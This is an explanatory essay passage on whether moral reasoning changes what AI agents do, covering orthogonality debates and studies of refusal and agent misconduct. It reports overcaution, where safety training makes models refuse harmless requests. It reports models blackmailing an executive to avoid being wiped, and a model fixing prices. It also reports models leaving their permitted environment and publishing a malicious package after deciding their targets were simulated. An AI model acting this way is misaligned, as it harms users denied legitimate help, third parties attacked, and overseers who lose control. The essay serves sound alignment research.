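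Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It can do without that part because it has little further need for complex information processing. Few agents could do without moral reasoning in the same way, since it may use the same machinery as reasoning about people in general.

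The argument for pruning therefore applies mainly to moral questions in the agent's own deliberation. It gives an agent a reason to remove its capacity for moral reasoning only if that capacity uses valuable resources and can be separated from the rest of its thinking. Even then, the agent has no reason from this argument to stop reasoning about other people's morality where that is useful.

### Reason as a package

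In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that the capacity for moral reasoning may come with the capacity for reasoning in general. They were responding to Sharon Street, who had argued that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were also objectively true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer found this persuasive for most moral beliefs, but not for the principle that we should do what is best for everyone. An animal that acted on this principle wouldn't favour itself or its relatives, so evolution is unlikely to have selected for the belief directly.

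They suggested that people can grasp the principle because reason "comes as a package that could not be economically divided by evolutionary pressures", in a passage Hauskeller (2015) quotes in a blog post on their paper. A mind too limited for advanced mathematics and moral truth would also lack abilities that help it survive. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, restates the point that rationality has clear survival value even if grasping this one principle has none.

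Davies (2015) explains why evolution might produce such a package. Believing Fermat's last theorem doesn't help anyone reproduce, but the ability that leads people to believe it probably also gives them complex beliefs that do. Creatures that could discover only useful truths might do better still, but they are unlikely to evolve, partly because which truths are useful can change over time, and evolution produces traits that are good enough, not necessarily the best. Moral reasoning would then be a by-product, like the weight of the polar bear's coat.

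The skills involved in reasoning may be less tightly linked than this suggests. Mähringer (2023), in *Reason monolithism*, argues that it is scientifically problematic to treat reason as one capacity that leads everyone who acquires it to the same conclusions. If reason is a collection of separate skills, selection could weaken some and keep others. An agent that can edit its own program, or a developer with good tools, might also be able to separate skills that evolution could not.

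Hauskeller objects instead that if the moral principle is a by-product of a useful ability, that already explains why people believe it, and we don't need to add that it is true. This is a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence of objective ethics, but not for the claim that moral reasoning can survive as a by-product.

Even if the package can't be divided, the argument supports only the claim that the agent would keep the capacity for moral reasoning, not that it would use it. Someone who can follow a proof of Fermat's last theorem may never think about it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer were also discussing reasoning that can affect action. They maintain that there is an alternative to Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Point of View of the Universe* notes. People who acted on their principle would leave fewer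 offspring. If the package can preserve reasoning that reduces fitness, it should more easily preserve reasoning that only wastes a little time.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would seriously damage the other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an intelligent agent would go on noticing that a job will hurt someone, because noticing this is part of understanding the situation. But it might not ask whether the hurt is a reason to decline the job.

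### Dealing with people who care

An agent that deals with people has a use for moral understanding. The scheduler discussed earlier, for example, considered who might be harmed so that it could avoid complaints. Müller and Cannon (2021) observe in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an agent with superhuman skill at achieving goals would seem to need an understanding of other agents, their intentions and their ethical reflection. This reasoning can affect the agent's actions, because a wrong prediction about people can lead to a worse choice.

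Yudkowsky says on Arbital that a paperclip maker never considers what is right, even when it predicts human moral opinion. It considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan will produce. "Will the customers think this job is wrong?" is also a factual question, and its answer can differ from the answer to "Is this job wrong?" If the customers object to moving horses on a Friday because they think it brings bad luck, the scheduler needs to know about the superstition, but not whether it is justified.

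But the two questions can require nearly the same work. Suppose an ethics committee approves the firm's contracts, and its members think carefully and change their minds when they hear good arguments. To predict their verdict on a new kind of job, the scheduler may have to go through the arguments as they would. To persuade them, it has to find arguments they won't see through. It then does almost everything a sincere moral reasoner would do, but uses the conclusion to forecast a vote.

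Bargaining can give an agent that does not care about morality a reason to start caring about one part of it. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it to keep its commitments. If they can inspect its goals, it may do better to make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. Its reasoning about promises could then affect its actions even when it would gain by breaking one.

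All these uses depend on other people influencing what the agent gets. An agent that needed no one's cooperation would gain much less from predicting moral opinion and, like the sea squirt on its rock, might no longer need the capacity to do so. It could still keep that capacity in case it met other moral beings later, if that used few resources.

### Learning morality from text

A language model can acquire moral reasoning without having any aim that the reasoning serves. In pretraining it learns to predict text that people wrote, including sermons, legal judgments, advice columns and arguments about war. A model that can follow a moral argument should predict the next line better than one that can't, so gradient descent should favour the ability. At that stage the reasoning is useful because it lowers the loss by helping the model predict what people will write.

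If a haulage firm then briefly trained the model only on ordinary bookings, the model's capacity for moral reasoning would probably survive, because weight decay is slow and that capacity probably shares weights with the model's general understanding of people and arguments.

It is harder to say whether the model would use moral reasoning in its own deliberation, because it writes that deliberation token by token, as it learned to do by predicting other people's text. It might write that a job seems unfair simply because people often write such things when they plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a remark changes the booking.

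### Does superintelligence include ethical competence?

Writers on AI usually use *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Ethics is one of those fields, so a superintelligence should be good at it. Müller and Cannon use this point against the standard argument that AI could threaten human survival. They say that an AI would need *general intelligence* to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, which finds means to a given goal. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do.

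Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that it could come to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can think beyond the game about its power supply, they see no reason for it to stop before it considers whether its goal is a good one.

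The value of computation may explain why a program that cares only about winning games would think about being turned off but not about whether promises matter in themselves. Being turned off would affect how many games it wins, so thinking about the danger can change what it does. The program might also be able to think about the question about promises, but it would have no use for that thinking because it couldn't change what the program does.

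Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any moral claim that we can. But suppose a Go-playing program considers the claim that keeping a promise is better even when it doesn't change the number of wins. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe false claims. If "better" means something independent of the program's goal, such as fewer violations of the Ten Commandments, the program might accept the claim and carry on as before, because it doesn't care about the commandments.

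Häggström thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, but that it is unclear how often, and that this may depend on its design. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which is weak evidence that more intelligent agents would reflect even more.

He expects this reflection to rarely change the goal, because the agent would judge the alternatives by its present goal. A paperclip maker that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually its current one. It would switch if a more powerful agent promised it a mountain of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise. The paperclip maker doesn't ask what is right in either case, so an agent can reflect on its goals without any moral reasoning.

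Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act accordingly. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his case is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

Dung argues that the objection from ethical competence misreads the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. It could reconsider its goals but would normally have no motive to change them.

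One difficulty is that people often do revise what seem to be their final goals. Dung replies that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Alternatively, AI systems may differ from us, since developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system towards almost any reward. For example, some video-game programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung says it remains an open question whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with such varied rewards. A trained model's goal may also differ from its reward, as it does in Carlsmith's schemers.

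Müller and Cannon, Häggström, and Dung can therefore all agree that a superintelligence could reason about morality. They disagree about whether it would use that reasoning to decide what to want. An agent would have more reason to do so if it were unsure of its own goals. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life partly because they don't clearly know what they ultimately want, and a trained network might be in the same position.

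Suppose the scheduler thinks there is a 10% chance that it cares about wrongness, in which case a wrong job would be worth 40 to it instead of 100. About 3% of its jobs are wrong. If it does care, checking every job and declining the wrong ones gains $0.03 \times (90 - 40) = 1.5$ per job, or 1.0 after subtracting 0.5 for the check. That comes to 10,000 over ten thousand jobs, so settling the question once is worth up to $0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$. If the scheduler were already certain that it didn't care, settling the question would be worth nothing.

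### If reasoning changes what an agent wants

Most of these arguments treat an agent's goals as fixed while it thinks. Jessica Taylor doubts that goals and reasoning are so separate. Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* is that agents tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, but don't all arrive at the same ones. The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explains the idea by saying that parts of what we call values are entangled with an agent's concepts, its language and its model of itself, all of which change as its thinking improves.

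Suppose the scheduler wants to avoid disturbing its customers. When it works out why disturbing them matters, it may find no relevant difference between a customer and a neighbour whom the delivery lorry wakes. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice more of these symmetries and adjust their values to fit. Moral reasoning that has no effect on today's bookings might then have a large effect on next year's, because the scheduler's values would have changed.

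This could give an agent a reason to avoid moral reasoning. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and knows he would kill people after taking it. A paperclip maker that expected moral reflection to weaken its interest in paperclips would have the same kind of reason to avoid reflecting. It would avoid the reasoning because it expected the reasoning to change its actions, much as the evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem refuses to look inside the box. But if values shift with understanding in general, as Taylor thinks, the agent may not be able to prevent the change without giving up knowledge it needs.

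The April 2026 essay adds that these changes have a direction. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, selection favours those that value intelligence and keep their options open. The essay accepts that a mind could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that a paperclip maker is possible. But a paperclip maker has to translate "paperclip" into new terms whenever its understanding of physics changes, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that want greater capability for its own sake don't have this burden. The essay also argues that goals broaden as intelligence grows. In humans, for example, an urge to explore the next valley turned into a project to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

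Selection of this kind wouldn't favour moral agents in particular. But an agent that valued understanding for its own sake might study morality along with everything else, unless selection could remove its curiosity about morality without weakening its curiosity about physics.

Critics objected that the essay doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. As Arbital presents it, the thesis concerns which agents it is possible to design and leaves open which would win a competition. The essay concedes that all sorts of minds are possible, and disputes only that realistic training and competition would leave a superintelligence with a narrow goal.

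Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants are enormously successful because they suit their particular environments. The commenter suggested that small programs that copy themselves quickly and take useful mechanisms from each other might likewise outcompete a few very intelligent agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the world, and that if they were, humans could change the environment faster than the ants could adapt.

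The author thinks the strongest objection is that an agent with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals before selection could act on it. The author replies that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against unexpected threats. But the agent could value intelligence purely as a means and keep its narrow goal, just as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker studies electromagnetism only to make more paperclips. The essay offers no experiments, but it lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep exactly the goals they were trained on through major changes in how they understand the world.

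## Does moral reasoning in current language models change what they do?

Moral reasoning sometimes changes what current language models do. When small open models decide whether to refuse a request, their written thinking seldom changes the outcome, and even the strongest models sometimes state an ethical objection and then act against it. But training a model on ethical explanations can greatly reduce its harmful behaviour, and a single statement in an agent's reasoning can make it call off an attack.

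### Refusing a request

Some developers train models to reason about written safety principles before they answer, hoping this will help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether thinking helps in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They used four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which sounded harmful. Four classifiers judged whether each final reply was a refusal.

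They first trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model goes on to refuse than to one that it goes on to accept. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word of the thinking predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state.

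This doesn't show that the thinking has no effect. A teacher who reads an exam question can often predict whether a pupil will get it right, but the pupil still has to work out the answer. The probe might likewise detect features of the request that will lead the model to refuse once it has thought about them. To find out whether the thinking affects the decision, researchers have to shorten or remove it.

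Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each request, cut them at various points and had the model give eight final replies from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction that are refusals. This measure is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the thinking was kept. A single differing reply gives 0.44, so all eight replies must have agreed for more than half of the chains cut at that point. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking.

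However, this measure compares replies from the same cut with each other, not with the replies after the full thinking. A model that always complied after 20% of its thinking and always refused after all of it would also score zero. In fact, most of the models tended to comply more often when the cut came later.

Switching the thinking off is a better test of whether it is idle. For each request, Ri and colleagues compared the majority outcome of 32 replies with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. For those requests, the written thinking may have been idle, or it may have been redundant because the model did the same reasoning silently. It may also have changed how often each outcome occurred without changing the majority.

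Thinking changed the majority outcome for the remaining 3–30% of requests, but no model consistently became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

### Apparent changes of mind

A chain of thought can look like deliberation, with a worry about safety followed by a reason to help. Ri and colleagues had three larger models label each sentence in the chains as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched from one leaning to the other at least once.

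The study measured the effect of each swing by sampling 100 final replies from just before it and 100 from just after. About 74% of swings came when at least 95% of the replies already had the same outcome, and 71–92% of swings, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference. The swings that did make a difference nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text favoured. These effective swings were rare. Olmo produced about one for every five chains, and GPT-OSS-20B about one for every eleven.

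Text at the start of the thinking can have a much larger effect. The table shows the results of one safety method, which begins every chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first."

| Model | Complied with harmful requests: before → after | Refused harmless requests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
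| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

The added sentence changed what the models did, so their written thinking has some effect on their actions. But it made them more cautious about everything, and it also made swings rarer. The number of effective swings in Olmo's thinking fell by 85%.

### Refusing to help break a bad rule

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models with requests for help in getting round rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. The 18 model configurations included Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which were among the leading models of early 2026. The models declined to help in 75.4% of cases, even though 57.5% of all replies considered whether the rule deserved obedience.

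Considering that question seems to have made little difference. It came up in 56.5% of the replies that didn't help and, the totals imply, in about 61% of those that did. This is only a correlation, and some models may have concluded that the rule was sound, while others may have accepted that it was unjust but thought breaking it was too dangerous. The models did respond somewhat to the quality of the rule, since they helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and only 4.2% of requests to evade good ones.

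GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of the bad-rule requests with thinking on and 9.9% with it off, so thinking didn't make the model more willing to help overall. Thinking may still have changed its responses to individual requests, with the changes cancelling out in the totals.

### Answering a moral dilemma

When someone asks a model for moral advice, its reasoning is usually part of the answer, so removing it changes what the person receives, even though the reasoning may have no effect on the verdict.

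Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them. Leading models are good at recognising moral reasons. In one test, philosophers wrote marking criteria for analyses of moral cases, and the best models' analyses scored about 60–70%. When Lazar and a colleague gave models the task of writing the criteria, the models scored up to 89%. Models also picked out much the same morally relevant features of a case when irrelevant details were added.

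These tests measure the quality of moral reasoning, not its effect on the verdict. Lazar notes that current models can easily justify any side of a problem, and suggests that coherent judgements across many cases would give more confidence that the justifications reflect what determines the model's verdicts. Lazar's group therefore took a set of statements, wrote seven versions of each that differed in importance, and had models choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as its importance rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. But even perfect coherence wouldn't show that the reasoning affects the verdicts, because a model could reach stable verdicts before writing the explanations.

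### Objecting and acting anyway

In 2025 Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some resorted to blackmail to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote one model's reasoning from this test in *Teaching Claude Why*. The model, whose goal is to serve American interests, learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It writes that using the affair is "an ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail. It then reasons that being wiped would stop it from serving its goal, and goes ahead with the blackmail.

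Newer models have behaved similarly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

The objection to blackmail might have played no part in the decision, or it might have counted against the plan but been too weak to stop it, like a moral judgement that lowers the value of the scheduler's job by only 2. We can't tell which from reading the reasoning.

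An experimenter could test whether the objection affects the scheduler's choice by lowering the value of the job step by step. Declining is worth 90, so without the objection the scheduler starts declining when the job is worth less than 90. If the objection affects the choice, the scheduler starts declining below 92 instead. Otherwise the threshold stays at 90. With a language model, the experimenter could vary how pressing the goal is and measure how often the model blackmails with and without the objection. If the objection affects the model's choice, it should make blackmail less common in at least some versions. The experimenter would also have to keep the objection from reappearing later in the text.

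Macar and colleagues did part of this with four open models in a version of the blackmail scenario. They found that the models' statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. So the motives a model states may also have little influence on what it does.

These experiments are also some of the best evidence that written objections can change what a model does. The inserted sentences that sharply reduced blackmail were ones the model itself had produced at that point. They included ethical questions such as "But is that ethical?", practical doubts and suggestions to pause, so the overall reduction doesn't measure the effect of ethical reasoning alone.

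### Acting over many steps

An agent that works for hours keeps rereading its own reasoning, so a few sentences of it can affect many later actions. Anthropic studied this effect after some of its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

One of them, Claude Mythos 5, planned to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated, and eventually published the package, which fifteen outside machines installed.

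Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to this plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs, so acknowledging the risk made no measurable difference to how often it did so over that range of situations.

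When a line of computer output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It also responded to a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder. A consideration that changes an agent's next step can therefore have much less effect a few steps later.

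Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic then began the model's reasoning with various statements and counted how often it stopped within ten turns.

| Statement at the start of the reasoning | Replays in which the model stopped |
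|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |
| The environment is real | 100% |

This model's reasoning could therefore determine its actions, but the statements in it changed the model's beliefs about the facts, not its moral principles. In the experiment, the model would stop once its reasoning included a statement that the target was real. This doesn't show that the model had to think about why attacking a real company would be wrong.

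A moral objection may also affect what an agent concludes about the facts. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 replies it said it wouldn't attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued with its task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing its plans. The objection changes the model's actions if it leads the model to narrow its plans, but changes only its reasoning if all the model does is look for a reason why the objection doesn't apply.

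In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the results don't show what they would do to a real target.

### Training on ethical reasons

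The strongest evidence that moral reasoning can improve conduct comes from training. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar incentives reduced this only to 15%.

They then generated new examples under instructions that encouraged honesty, openness and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new set. The best version reduced harmful conduct to about 3%.

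A much smaller set of examples worked even better. In these, the assistant advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, but never faced such a temptation itself. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the written principles that Anthropic wants it to follow. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the rate of harmful conduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

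Learning the reasons may also help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

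These results show that training on ethical reasons can change what a model does, but not that the trained model has to go through those reasons before acting. The training examples gave the reasons in the assistant's replies, with extended thinking switched off. The training may have changed the model's general character, which produced both the good behaviour and the ethical explanations. Researchers could test this by keeping ethical considerations out of the trained model's reasoning and seeing whether the blackmail returns. If it doesn't, the written reasoning is idle or redundant in those situations, even though training on such reasoning was useful.

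Training on safety reasoning can also make a model too cautious. Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 published examples of such reasoning. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. They tried five other training methods, and none consistently improved both rates across the four models. The blackmail and sabotage rates that Kutasov and colleagues report wouldn't reveal this overcaution.

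### From small models to the strongest ones

Ri and colleagues removed or shortened the thinking only in models with at most 20 billion parameters. In the larger Qwen3-32B, they found a similar pattern of internal signals, with eventual refusals and compliances easiest to tell apart at the start and end of the thinking. This doesn't show whether the thinking affected what the model did.

The results for refusals probably carry over to some stronger models, since thinking barely changed how often GPT-5.4 helped people evade bad rules. Stronger models can also do more within a forward pass, so they may need written reasoning even less for simple moral judgements, just as they need it less for simple factual questions. But on subtle cases they might gain more from thinking than small models do, because they reason better.

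The results are a poor guide to agents on long tasks, which have to build on plans and conclusions they wrote down earlier. Anthropic's experiments show that such text can have a very large effect in strong models. But Anthropic chose the runs it used because something had gone wrong in them, so the experiments don't show how often moral reasoning changes what an agent does in ordinary work.
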